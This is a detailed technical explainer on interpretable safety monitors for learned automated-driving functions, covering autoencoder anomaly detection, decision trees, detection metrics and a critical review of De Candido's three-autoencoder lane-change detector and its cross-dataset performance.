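# Interpretable safety monitors for learned driving functions: autoencoders, decision trees and what explanation costs in detection

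## How a safety monitor checks a learned driving function

Engineers train many of an automated car's functions on recorded examples rather than programming them rule by rule. One such function finds pedestrians in a camera image, and another predicts what nearby traffic will do next. A safety monitor is a separate program that checks a learned driving function while the vehicle is running, and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when the car should not rely on the function's output. Many monitors are neural networks too, so an engineer investigating an alarm may have to explain two opaque programs. Interpretable monitors raise alarms for reasons that a person can read, for instance that a car was moving sideways faster than cars in the training data do. Such reasons help with debugging and with persuading a regulator, but a monitor simple enough to read may miss failures that a more complex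 one would catch.

A car is driving itself along the middle lane of a motorway at 110 km/h, and to its right a second car is catching up with a lorry. A neural network receives measurements of the second car and predicts that it will stay in its lane. The automated car can carry on if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the second car is about to pull out in front, and each half second of warning gives the automated car another 15 metres in which to react. *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, uses this prediction task as its test case and lists twelve possible input attributes. Six describe the second car's own movement (speed and acceleration along and across the lane, and distance to the marking on either side), and six are gaps to the vehicles around it. The safety monitor may have the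 same attributes and the network's prediction to work with, but like the network, it has no data on what the second car does next.

### The doer and the checker

Safety engineers call this division of labour doer/checker. The doer, which may be a neural network of any size, makes a proposal, and the checker, usually a much simpler program, lets it through or blocks it. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommended this design to separate the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions, so that engineers could keep using existing software safety methods.

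Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. Researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) used this in a design where the main controller must submit a certificate with each command, setting out its analysis of the scene. A certifier uses the certificate to approve or reject the command. If it rejects the command, a simpler controller brings the car to a safe stop. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019) describes a design error that makes such a check worthless, in which the controller can overrule its checker and so pass off an unsafe action as safe.

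The pattern suits motion planning well because a checker can compute, without learning, whether a planned manoeuvre keeps a minimum distance to every surrounding vehicle. Perception is harder to check, and *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), a conference keynote abstract, makes the same distinction. De Candido points out that a safety envelope around the whole car leaves the learned functions inside it unexamined. Lane-change prediction has the same difficulty as perception, because no formula gives the correct answer when the monitor needs it. The answer is known only a few seconds later, when the neighbouring vehicle has or has not crossed the lane marking.

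*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts monitors into three types by the sign of trouble they look for. The first type checks whether the car is still within its operational design domain, the specified roads, weather and speeds for which engineers designed the function. It raises an alarm when, for example, snow begins to fall on a car approved for dry roads. The second type looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, such as those from a car sliding sideways, even in bright sunshine. The third type looks for inputs on which this particular network gives wrong answers, even if they look ordinary.

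A network can handle an unusual input correctly, such as a strange-looking car, and misread an ordinary one. For this reason, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that researchers should score monitors by the wrong outputs they catch. Anomaly detectors score how much an input differs from the training data and flag scores above a threshold, so even a detector that flags every unusual input can miss errors on ordinary ones.

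### After the alarm

Most studies don't cover what happens after the monitor raises a flag, but a real car has to respond. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the usual response is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect function. A car that depends on cameras may have no such controller. It would then have to hand over to a human driver, which is hazardous if the situation needs a fast reaction, or brake hard, which may be dangerous on a motorway.

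With a lane-change predictor, the car can respond more mildly by assuming that the neighbouring vehicle is about to pull out and widening the gap. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends this kind of hedging in general, such as slowing down for an object that the vision system cannot yet identify. Other remedies depend on the cause of the alarm. A backup sensor helps if the main one has failed, and image-cleaning software can help against fog, but neither helps with a type of vehicle that was missing from the training data. A readable alarm is useful here because it can indicate which remedy is needed. Afterwards, engineers can label the flagged recordings and retrain the function on them.

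### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Conventional car software starts from written requirements. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, arranges development as a V. Engineers work down the left arm from safety requirements to code, then up the right arm, testing each level against the matching requirements. This works well with a simple sensor. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can turn that requirement into a rule that compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser detects, and can then test the rule.

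Engineers cannot write a comparable rule for a lane-change predictor. "Predict a lane change whenever one is coming" restates the goal and does not specify which measurements should lead to which prediction. Engineers turned to training data because they could not specify this themselves. The National Academies conclude that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs.

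For lane-change prediction, the examples often come from highD, which Krajewski, Bock and colleagues published in *The highD Dataset* (2018). They used a camera drone to record 16.5 hours of traffic at 25 frames a second on six stretches of German motorway near Cologne, and extracted the paths of 110,000 vehicles, including 5,600 complete lane changes. They flew only by day in sunny, windless weather, and the traffic is mostly fast, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out. A function that learns from highD alone therefore gets no examples of rain or darkness and few of traffic jams.

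For inputs that are not among the training examples, engineers have to assume that similar inputs call for similar answers. The network's own confidence is a poor guide to when this assumption fails, because neural networks can be highly confident in wrong outputs. Under a newer standard, ISO 21448, each hazard needs quantitative acceptance criteria. In principle that covers learned functions, but Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* that the standard does not specify the criteria for such functions. Testing before release therefore leaves some risk that has to be handled on the road. The National Academies want every learned component to have its own novelty detector for this purpose, though they concede that novelty detection is never perfect. Results from such a detector can serve as evidence in a safety case, the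 structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

### How an autoencoder detects anomalies

An anomaly detector needs only normal data, not a list of possible failures. A popular design is the autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle layer. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the input into a few numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from them. Training requires no labels and adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt input as close as possible to the original.

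Because the waist holds fewer numbers than the input, the network cannot simply copy the input and has to use regularities in the data, of which motorway traffic has many. In a lane 3.75 m wide, the distances from the middle of a car to the left and right markings always add up to 3.75 m, so one number can carry both. When an input breaks the regularities of the training data, the decoder still tends to produce a version that fits them, which is far from the original.

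The reconstruction error measures how far. For an input x with n values and its rebuilt version x̂,

e(x) = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

and the detector raises an alarm if e(x) exceeds a threshold τ. If the input is a short recording and not a single moment, the sum runs over every attribute at every time step. To choose τ, engineers run the trained autoencoder on normal data that they kept out of training and look at the spread of the errors. One simple rule, which De Candido tries among others, sets τ to the mean error plus three standard deviations.

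This invented example uses three signals, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Zero means no sideways movement, or a car in the middle of its lane. Suppose the errors on normal data have a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.001. Then τ = 0.002 + 3 × 0.001 = 0.005.

| Signal | Car A | Rebuilt | Squared error | Car B | Rebuilt | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways speed | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.0004 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.2500 |
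| Distance to left marking | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.0001 | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Distance to right marking | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Sum | | | 0.0006 | | | 0.2700 |

Car A passes. Car B's reconstruction error is 54 times the threshold, and sideways speed accounts for 93% of it. That share partly explains why Car B fails, but it may be misleading. The autoencoder compresses all the signals into the same few numbers, so one odd value can distort the reconstruction of the others.

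If the errors followed a bell curve, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would flag about 0.13% of normal inputs. Squared errors rarely follow one, because they cannot fall below zero and tend to have a long upper tail, so engineers have to measure the real share. Another weakness is that the autoencoder and the driving function are different networks. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks may learn different features from the same data, so an input that the autoencoder reconstructs well can still mislead the driving function.

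### How a decision tree works

A decision tree reaches its output through a sequence of yes/no tests on input attributes. The training program starts with all the labelled examples in one group, tries every attribute with every useful cut-off, and keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. It repeats this within each group until the group is pure or too small to split, or the tree reaches a depth limit. A common measure of mixture is Gini impurity, which for two classes with shares p and q is 1 − p² − q². It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture.

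Suppose there are 100 recorded moments, 80 from cars that stayed in their lane and 20 from cars about to leave it. The impurity is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The best first test turns out to be whether the car is moving towards a marking faster than 0.3 m/s. Of the 24 moments above that speed, 18 precede a lane change; of the 76 others, only 2 do. The average impurity, weighted by group size, drops to 0.13. Within the fast group the program then finds that distance to the marking separates the cases almost completely. Splitting the slow group would gain too little, so growth stops with two tests and three possible endings:

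- Sideways speed 0.3 m/s or less: stays in lane (76 moments, 2 of them wrong).
- Sideways speed above 0.3 m/s, marking at least 0.8 m away: stays in lane (7 moments, 1 wrong).
- Sideways speed above 0.3 m/s, marking less than 0.8 m away: changes lane (17 moments, none wrong).

An engineer reads the tree by following one path through it. Suppose the neural network predicts "stays in lane" for a car moving at 0.5 m/s towards a marking 0.6 m away, but the tree's path ends at "changes lane". The monitor can report the disagreement together with those two measurements. The engineer can then question the tree's answer, and if 0.8 m is the wrong cut-off for lorries, it is obvious which number to change. Large trees lose this advantage. A tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024 endings, and although each path is still short, nobody can remember the whole tree. De Candido therefore counts decision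 trees as transparent only if they are not extremely deep.

### Three ways to keep a monitor readable

In the small tree, the explanation and the computation are the same thing. A heat map over a camera image is different. It colours the regions that seem to have influenced a network's output most, but it comes from a separate procedure that somebody applies to a finished network, and the network goes on computing its answer as before. Researchers call models of the first sort intrinsically interpretable and explanations of the second sort post-hoc. A post-hoc explanation can be helpful and still be wrong about what the model did, whereas an intrinsically interpretable model leaves no gap for that error. (It can be wrong about the road, of course.)

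To make a monitor interpretable, designers can start by choosing inputs that engineers understand. An engineer can interpret an alarm about sideways speed in metres per second, but not one about the brightness of a single pixel or the activity of a single neuron inside the driving function. Dario and colleagues describe rules written on neuron values as opaque and uninformative for system safety. However, readable inputs do not make the model that combines them readable, and they depend on an earlier program having measured quantities such as speed correctly.

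Another way is to leave the complex model unchanged and train a surrogate, a simple model that reproduces its outputs. The surrogate is trained on the complex model's answers, not on what really happened on the road. Fidelity is how often the two models agree, which differs from how often the surrogate is right. Suppose a complex monitor gives the right yes/no answer in 950 of 1,000 moments, and a decision tree agrees with it in 970. The tree could be right in as few as 920 moments, if all 30 disagreements fall where the monitor was right, or as many as 980, if they all fall where it was wrong. A tree with perfect fidelity would make the same 50 mistakes as the monitor.

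The trade-off also depends on where the surrogate runs. If it replaces the complex monitor in the car, its explanations are exact, but any loss of detection affects the car's monitoring. If it is used only offline to explain alarms that the complex monitor raised, detection does not suffer, but in those 30 moments it explains a different answer from the one the complex monitor gave.

Finally, designers can restrict the architecture so that the monitor, or the driving function itself, combines its inputs only in ways that a person can write out. An extreme case is a sum with one term per attribute, which lets anyone see how much each attribute added. Such a sum cannot learn that a sideways drift means one thing behind a slow lorry and another on an empty road, unless the designer adds a term for that combination. Designers can also combine several of these methods, for instance by placing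 short written rules on top of neural networks that receive only physical measurements. Researchers disagree about whether making a model readable has to make it less accurate.

### Measuring detection

To test how well a monitor detects anomalies, engineers run it on recordings with known outcomes. They count the anomalies with and without an alarm, and the normal moments with and without an alarm. They then calculate the usual measures from these four counts.

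- Recall is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are due to a real anomaly.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.
- The false alarm rate is the share of normal moments that raise an alarm.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal moment. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on any threshold.

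Evaluating a safety monitor first requires a definition of an anomaly. Ferreira and colleagues define anomalies as inputs on which the driving function fails, while in much other work, anomalies are inputs from outside the training distribution. The same monitor can score very differently under the two definitions.

Precision and the false alarm rate are easy to mix up, and when anomalies are rare they come far apart. Suppose a monitor checks one moment per second for 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours of driving, and 100 of those moments are anomalous. It catches 90 of them, a recall of 90%. The rest depends on what it does with the 99,900 normal moments:

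| False alarm rate | False alarms | Per hour | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 999 | 36 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.6 | 47% | 0.62 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.90 |

Even a false alarm rate of 1% means that eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Accuracy does not reveal this problem. The monitor in the top row is right in 99.0% of moments, which is less than the 99.9% that a monitor would achieve by never raising an alarm.

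The problem does not show up in AUROC either, because AUROC stays the same however rare the anomalies are. It also does not show up in another common measure, recall at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs. At that threshold the monitor rejects 5% of normal inputs, or 180 false alarms an hour at one check per second.

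## Detecting lane changes from the errors of three autoencoders

An autoencoder with a single threshold can only sort inputs into usual and unusual. One trained on ordinary motorway traffic would probably flag lane changes, because they are rare, but it would also flag emergency braking, and the error alone would not show which had happened. De Candido, Binder and Utschick (2021), in *An Interpretable Lane Change Detector Algorithm based on Deep Autoencoder Anomaly Detection*, trained three autoencoders instead, one on left lane changes, one on right lane changes and one on lane keeping. Each should reconstruct the manoeuvre it was trained on well and the others badly. A few written rules then compare the three reconstruction errors with thresholds and output a prediction.

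The result is a learned driving function, a lane-change predictor made of anomaly detectors. It is not yet a safety monitor for another predictor, although its parts could be used in one. De Candido's dissertation gives the rules, thresholds and test results.

### One second of driving at a time

The training data come from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. For each lane change, De Candido took the last four seconds before the centre of the vehicle crossed the lane marking, or 100 time steps at 25 per second. Lane-keeping recordings have the same length. A one-second window slides along each recording one step at a time, so every recording yields 100 − 25 + 1 = 76 overlapping windows.

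All the signals describe the observed car's own movement. The dissertation's table lists six such attributes, but its caption gives the number as five, and the windows in the experiments hold 5 × 25 values. An appendix instead gives the autoencoders ten input channels, the number of attributes that the lane-change networks in other chapters use. De Candido does not say which of the six signals is missing. One of the two distances to the lane markings would be the easiest to leave out, since either follows from the other.

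The detector receives no data on the surrounding traffic, such as a slow lorry that may be the reason for a lane change. De Candido chose the movement signals because earlier work had shown that autoencoders can reconstruct them. Newer predictors tend to use data on neighbouring vehicles as well. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025), which also uses highD, includes up to eight vehicles around the observed one.

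The three autoencoders share one architecture and differ only in their training data. The encoder has three convolutional layers, which slide short filters along the signals, and a final layer that outputs ten numbers. The decoder mirrors the encoder and turns the ten numbers back into 125. De Candido used 70% of the data for each manoeuvre to train the autoencoders, 10% to set the thresholds and 20% for testing. Neighbouring windows share 24 of their 25 steps, so a fair test requires all windows from the same recording to be in the same subset. The dissertation gives the split as shares of all windows, but it also reports warning times for whole recordings in the test set, which suggests that recordings were not divided between subsets.

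### The rules

For each window the program computes three reconstruction errors, e_left, e_right and e_keep, each over all 125 values. It also computes d, the change in e_keep since the previous time step. Each of these four quantities has its own threshold τ, and the full rule set is:

- Predict a left change if (e_keep ≥ τ_keep or d ≥ τ_d) and e_left < τ_left and e_right ≥ τ_right.
- Predict a right change if (e_keep ≥ τ_keep or d ≥ τ_d) and e_left ≥ τ_left and e_right < τ_right.
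- Otherwise predict lane keeping.

In words, a car is about to move left if its last second of driving doesn't resemble lane keeping (or is quickly becoming less like it), resembles the start of a left change, and doesn't resemble the start of a right change.

Most of the evidence for a lane change comes from the requirement that the opposite autoencoder must fail. The recordings of lane changes begin four seconds before the crossing, when many cars are still driving straight. Both lane-change autoencoders therefore learn to rebuild straight driving too, so the left-change error can be low even when a car is staying in its lane. The right-change autoencoder's failure to rebuild the window distinguishes a left change from straight driving.

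When the bracketed lane-keeping condition holds, the output depends on the other two autoencoders as follows:

| | Right-change error low | Right-change error high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-change error low | Lane keeping | Left change |
| Left-change error high | Right change | Lane keeping |

The bottom right cell is a serious weakness. If a car skids, or does anything else absent from the training data, all three autoencoders may fail. The rules then output "lane keeping", the most reassuring of the three answers, even though the three failures are strong evidence that the input is out of distribution.

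This invented example applies the rules to a car drifting left. All numbers are in units of 0.00001, and the thresholds are those De Candido published for the main version of the detector.

| Quantity | Published threshold | Early window | Later window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane-keeping error | 5.93 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Change in lane-keeping error | −7.50 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Left-change error | 27.2 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
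| Right-change error | 22.3 | 30.0 | 60.0 |

In the later window the lane-keeping error is above its threshold, the left-change error is below its own, and the right-change error is far above. All three parts of the first rule hold, and the detector predicts a left change. An engineer can check this by comparing a few numbers. (The thresholds are strict. An error of 27.2 units, spread over 125 values, is a typical miss of about 0.0015 per value, on signals scaled to run from −1 to 1.)

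### A threshold with the wrong sign

In the early window, the lane-keeping error is only 4.0, so by that test the car still appears to be keeping its lane. But the rule also accepts a change in the error of at least −7.50. The change here is +0.2, so the condition holds and the detector again predicts a left change. If the threshold were +7.50, the detector would predict lane keeping.

With the published value, the lane-keeping condition fails only if the error drops by more than 7.50 in a single time step and ends below 5.93, for instance from 13 to 5 within 0.04 seconds. This error normally rises as a car begins to leave its lane, so the condition would almost never block a prediction, and the lane-keeping autoencoder would be close to useless.

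The printed threshold of −7.50 for the change in error can't be the result of the stated formula. De Candido defines this threshold as the mean change plus three standard deviations, measured on validation data, so the mean change would have to be below −7.50. The changes within a recording add up to the last error minus the first, so the lane-keeping error would have to fall by more than 560 units over 75 steps. That is inconsistent with the threshold for the error itself, which is also three standard deviations above a mean but is only 5.93.

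The test results also show that the lane-keeping condition makes a clear difference, which is hardly possible with a threshold of −7.50. The most likely explanation is a sign error in the text, or a program that compared the values differently from the printed rule. Anyone who rebuilds the detector from the published numbers will in effect get one with two autoencoders. One strength of the design is that a reader can find this mistake with arithmetic, whereas nobody reading a paper about a recurrent network could spot one wrong weight among tens of thousands.

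### Choosing the thresholds

De Candido first set all four thresholds at the mean plus three standard deviations. This put the left-change threshold at 32.5 and the right-change threshold at 11.0, in the units of the example. For the main version, De Candido chose these two by searching over possible values and kept the lane-keeping thresholds unchanged.

De Candido searched for settings that gave a high F1 score and an early, steady warning. A detection counts as reliable if the prediction does not change between the first alarm and the moment the car crosses the marking. The reliable detection time is how long before the crossing such a detection begins. De Candido considered only settings that gave reliable detections for at least 90% of the validation data.

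No pair of thresholds met all the aims. An F1 score above 94% required a left-change threshold of 27.2 and a right-change threshold between 18.4 and 28.1. Warning of right changes more than 2.90 seconds ahead required a left-change threshold of 20.5 or lower, whereas the same warning time for left changes needed 20.5 or higher. These requirements conflict because raising the left-change threshold makes it easier for a window to pass as a left change but harder for the left-change autoencoder to "fail", which the rule for right changes depends on. De Candido chose 27.2 for left changes and 22.3 for right changes, which met the F1 target and the warning-time target for left changes but slightly reduced the warning time for right changes.

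De Candido sees this freedom as a main benefit of the design because engineers can set the thresholds to suit their requirements. That is fair, but the two thresholds are less intuitive than they seem because each one affects both directions. A more direct method is to start from an acceptable false alarm rate. *DeepGuard* (2021), which runs an autoencoder alongside a camera-based driving system, uses the reconstruction errors from normal driving to find the threshold that gives a chosen false alarm rate, such as 0.02.

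### Accuracy and warning time

De Candido compared three versions of the detector with three ordinary neural networks trained on the same data. Two are recurrent networks, an LSTM (long short-term memory) and a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which process a signal step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. Both designs come from earlier work on lane-change prediction. The third is a convolutional neural network (CNN). In the table, "reliable" is the share of lane changes with a reliable detection, and the times are average reliable detection times in seconds.

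| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Left: reliable | Left: time | Right: reliable | Right: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector, standard-deviation thresholds | 88.98% | 11.02% | 96.38% | 3.00 | 80.08% | 2.75 |
| Detector, searched thresholds | 94.87% | 5.13% | 95.02% | 2.97 | 90.54% | 2.84 |
| The same without the lane-keeping autoencoder | 95.32% | 4.68% | 94.80% | 3.00 | 90.34% | 2.87 |
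| GRU | 99.58% | 0.42% | 99.32% | 3.04 | 99.60% | 3.03 |
| LSTM | 99.62% | 0.38% | 99.77% | 3.04 | 99.60% | 3.03 |
| CNN | 99.68% | 0.32% | 100.00% | 3.04 | 100.00% | 3.04 |

The best version of the detector misclassifies 4.68% of windows and the CNN 0.32%, so the detector makes about fifteen times as many mistakes. The detector also fails to reliably detect roughly one in ten lane changes to the right, while the CNN reliably detects all of them. De Candido describes the detector as within 4.26 percentage points of the black-box networks and calls the loss slight, but that figure compares the best version of the detector with the weakest of the three networks. More importantly, comparing accuracies obscures the size of the gap when both are near 100%.

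The warning times look much closer, but the test could not have shown a large difference. A recording has 76 windows at 0.04 seconds each, so the longest possible warning time is 3.04 seconds. The CNN reached this maximum for every lane change, which means it gave the right answer from the first window. These recordings can't show how much earlier it might have done so.

The comparison with the CNN is also the cleanest, because the CNN has the same encoder as the autoencoders, with three outputs in place of the ten compressed numbers. A weaker encoder therefore can't explain the lost accuracy, but the training differs. The CNN learned from labelled examples of all three manoeuvres and could adjust its filters to whatever separates them. Each autoencoder learned from a single manoeuvre, and nothing in its training penalised it for rebuilding the other two just as well. The autoencoders often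 do rebuild the other two poorly, which is a hoped-for side effect of compression.

De Candido reports no false alarm rate for cars that keep their lane. At 25 windows a second, a rate of 1% would mean 900 wrong predictions an hour for each observed car, though these would group into fewer separate alarms because neighbouring windows overlap heavily.

### What the lane-keeping autoencoder adds

Removing the lane-keeping autoencoder raised accuracy from 94.87% to 95.32%. Without it, the bracketed condition always counts as true, so the decision depends only on the two lane-change autoencoders. The explanation can still state that a window resembles a left change and not a right one, but no longer that it has stopped resembling lane keeping. De Candido takes this as a direct example of explanation reducing performance.

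The lane-keeping condition can only block lane-change predictions. In the four-second recordings of lane changes, the correct label for every window is "lane change", even when the car has barely begun to move. Whenever the condition delays a prediction in these recordings until the lane-keeping error has grown, the detector loses a correct answer. It gains one only when the condition stops a false alarm in a lane-keeping recording. On this test set, the losses were slightly larger than the gains.

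De Candido also ran the detector on longer recordings, which start eight seconds before the crossing, and varied the lane-keeping threshold. At low thresholds, the average reliable detection time was 3.51 seconds for left changes and 3.15 seconds for right changes, but only about 73% of detections were reliable. At high thresholds, the reliable share rose to 94.4% for left changes and 96.0% for right changes, but the warnings were shorter.

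A very low lane-keeping threshold makes the condition true almost all the time, which is nearly the same as removing the autoencoder. If the two are equivalent, the lane-keeping autoencoder adds about twenty percentage points of reliability on eight-second recordings, where the car spends longer driving straight and a small wobble can set off a brief alarm. Real traffic is closer to these long recordings than to the short ones. The case for dropping the autoencoder, and for saying that this particular reason reduces accuracy, therefore seems to depend on where the recordings were cut.

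On the same long recordings, the LSTM warned of left changes 3.78 seconds ahead on average and of right changes 3.53 seconds ahead, with 97.06% and 96.58% of detections reliable. It warned earlier than the detector did at its earliest settings, and it was also more reliable than the detector at its most reliable settings. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 8 metres in the time gained over the earliest settings for left changes, and about 12 metres for right changes.

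De Candido answers that the LSTM's performance is fixed, whereas an engineer can tune the detector. This is the weakest part of the argument, because an engineer can tune a classifying network too. The network outputs a probability for each manoeuvre, and the engineer can require a probability of 0.9, or several agreeing windows in a row, before raising an alarm. Either would make warnings more reliable but later. An earlier chapter of the same dissertation uses a similar rule, which rejects a network's output if the network's internal features lie too far from those of the training data. The detector's thresholds may still be easier to reason about.

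### How much the explanation explains

De Candido, Binder and Utschick write that "the classification outputs are completely interpretable", because they depend only on the errors of three independently trained autoencoders. For the rules this is true. De Candido demonstrates it with three test recordings, plotting each error against its threshold. In one of them a car moves to the right, and the detector predicts this 4.2 seconds before the crossing, at the moment when the lane-keeping condition and both lane-change conditions are satisfied. The GRU had raised an alarm earlier but then went back to "lane keeping" for a while, and nothing in its output accounts for the reversal. In another, the detector predicts a left change 3.5 seconds ahead, before any of the networks. (These are single recordings. On average the LSTM is earlier.)

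De Candido could also see from the plots that the detector tends to warn late because the errors do not grow large enough until the manoeuvre is close, which gives engineers a specific problem to work on.

The method doesn't explain why an autoencoder fails to rebuild a window. When the right-change autoencoder fails, the car may have drifted towards the left marking or braked in a way that drivers rarely do before moving right, or the tracking software may have produced a jump in its position. All of these can lead to the same error value. The ten numbers in the middle of the autoencoder don't help to tell them apart, since no part of the training gives them a physical meaning. The explanation is therefore "this was a left change because a neural network could not reproduce it as a right change", and the reason why the network could not is as hidden as anything in the LSTM. The design usefully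 confines the opaque part to three components with a clear job each, but "completely interpretable" claims too much.

De Candido proposes to remedy this by computing the error for each signal separately. The detector might then report that the acceleration along the lane was typical of a left change and not of a right one. This would not affect detection, because the total error and the rules stay the same. However, each autoencoder compresses the signals together, so the signal with the largest error may not be the one that caused the high total error. An engineer could test for this by replacing the suspected signal with a typical one and checking whether the total error falls. De Candido also suggests looking up which training examples most influence a given reconstruction, so that an engineer could compare the flagged window with real recordings. The dissertation leaves both ideas for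 future work.

Other researchers have made different parts of the system interpretable, for example by restricting the predictor's own architecture or by fitting decision trees to a network's internal features. *Interpretable Classifiers Based on Time-Series Motifs for Lane Change Prediction* uses motifs, short patterns that recur in a signal, and aims to find the reasons behind wrong decisions that could lead to accidents. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) proposes a framework for causal explanations.

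### From German to American motorways

The detector was trained and tested on highD. Another chapter of the dissertation shows that such a test may reveal little about performance on other roads. De Candido trained ten kinds of neural network to predict lane changes and tested each on two datasets, highD and NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation). NGSIM contains about an hour and a half of traffic on two American highways, filmed from the tops of tall buildings.

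To make the datasets comparable, De Candido converted the NGSIM measurements to metric units, reduced highD from 25 to 10 time steps a second and balanced the number of recordings of the three manoeuvres. That left 2,274 recordings of each manoeuvre from highD and 500 of each from NGSIM. The networks sorted three-second pieces of these recordings into five classes: lane keeping, and a nearer and a more distant lane change to each side.

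Almost all the networks trained on highD scored above 95% on other highD recordings. On NGSIM, none reached 35%, where random guessing among five classes would score 20%. The dissertation's abstract reports a loss of up to 70%, and the chapter reports an average drop of 72%. Whether that drop is in percentage points or relative, the typical network was right about a quarter of the time on NGSIM. Networks trained on NGSIM dropped by only 25% on average when tested on highD, but they had not been very accurate on NGSIM to begin with, possibly because they had so little training data.

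The averages show part of the cause. Traffic is slower and denser in NGSIM than in highD, and drivers in NGSIM change lanes to the left about three times as often as to the right, while in highD right changes are slightly more common. De Candido also trained a network to tell which dataset a recording came from. It was right 97% of the time, but when the two groups of recordings came from the same dataset, it did no better than chance.

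Both datasets fit the same simple description of a motorway by day with clear lane markings. A monitor that checked only whether the car was inside an operational design domain defined in those terms would therefore raise no alarm, even though the lane-change predictor was wrong three times out of four.

Engineers who have some recordings from the new country can retrain the network on them, but plain retraining makes it forget the old one. De Candido's answer is to add a penalty during retraining. The network minimises

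(1 − ζ) × classification error on the new data + ζ × distance between its new and old internal features

where ζ lies between 0 and 1. With ζ at 0, the network learns the new roads and does badly on the old. As ζ approaches 1, it keeps most of its old accuracy and still gains some on the new roads. The engineer has to choose the balance. Researchers have gone on studying predictions across different groups of drivers, and *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) does so with two other datasets, exiD and one from Hong Kong.

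De Candido reports no test of the three-autoencoder detector on NGSIM. It could not have run there unchanged, because the two datasets have different time steps and do not share the distances to the lane markings. If adapted, it would probably miss lane changes, since unfamiliar speeds and accelerations would probably raise all three errors at once, and the detector outputs "lane keeping" whenever both lane-change errors are above their thresholds. The problem would be obvious from the errors but not from the predictions.

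### Using the detector as a monitor

The published error rates make the detector a poor safety monitor if it runs next to another predictor and raises an alarm whenever the two disagree. If the other predictor is the CNN and the two never make a mistake on the same window, they would disagree on 4.68% + 0.32% = 5.00% of windows. The CNN would be wrong in only 0.32 / 5.00 = 6.4% of those, so about fifteen alarms in sixteen would be false. The two probably share some mistakes because they learned from the same recordings, and this would reduce the proportion of useful alarms further.

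An engineer could do better by raising an alarm only when the network predicts lane keeping and the detector predicts a lane change, which is the dangerous kind of disagreement. A false alarm would then only make the automated car leave a larger gap. To judge whether that is tolerable, the engineer would need the detector's errors for each manoeuvre, which De Candido does not give.

Using the three errors directly makes more sense. A fourth rule could output "unknown manoeuvre" whenever all three exceed their thresholds, and the car could then rely less on the other predictor's output, whatever it was. This would correct the bottom right cell of the rule table, and an engineer could still interpret the alarm. The thresholds would have to be chosen again, since De Candido chose them to separate left from right lane changes, not familiar from unfamiliar driving. The evaluation would also need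 recordings on which the other predictor fails, for instance from NGSIM, and a count of how many of those failures coincide with an alarm.

Some related systems were designed from the start to check other systems. *DeepGuard* trains its autoencoders on images from normal driving and uses the reconstruction error to predict when a separate driving system will behave inconsistently. In *Deep-Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Lane-Changing Decisions*, Wang, Lin and colleagues test whether a lane-changing decision is anomalous given the information behind it, which may be wrong because of a failed sensor, a communication fault or an attack. Their detector examines the decision itself. The three autoencoders receive only the movement of the observed car, so even with a fourth rule they could report that the driving is unfamiliar, but not that the other predictor is wrong.

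## A lane-change predictor with a deliberately restricted network

An engineer can read the rules of the three-autoencoder detector, but not the networks that supply the errors. From 2019 to 2021, Oliver Gallitz, Michael Botsch, Wolfgang Utschick and De Candido worked on lane-change predictors in which a different part was opaque. At first they used neural networks only to find useful patterns in the data, and made the predictions with models small enough to read. Later they made the predictions with a neural network, but restricted what it could learn.

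Audi paid for the project. According to Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt's *Validation by Design*, engineers commonly keep learned functions interpretable by using only shallow models. The project instead kept deep learning and constrained it at the design stage.

### Finding readable features

A decision tree tests one number at a time, so it works poorly on raw recordings. Two seconds of recording, with twelve attributes sampled 25 times a second, contain 600 numbers, and a single number, such as the sideways speed 1.48 seconds ago, means little. The tree needs features that summarise a stretch of the signal, such as the average sideways acceleration over the last half second. Engineers can design these features by hand, but they may miss useful ones.

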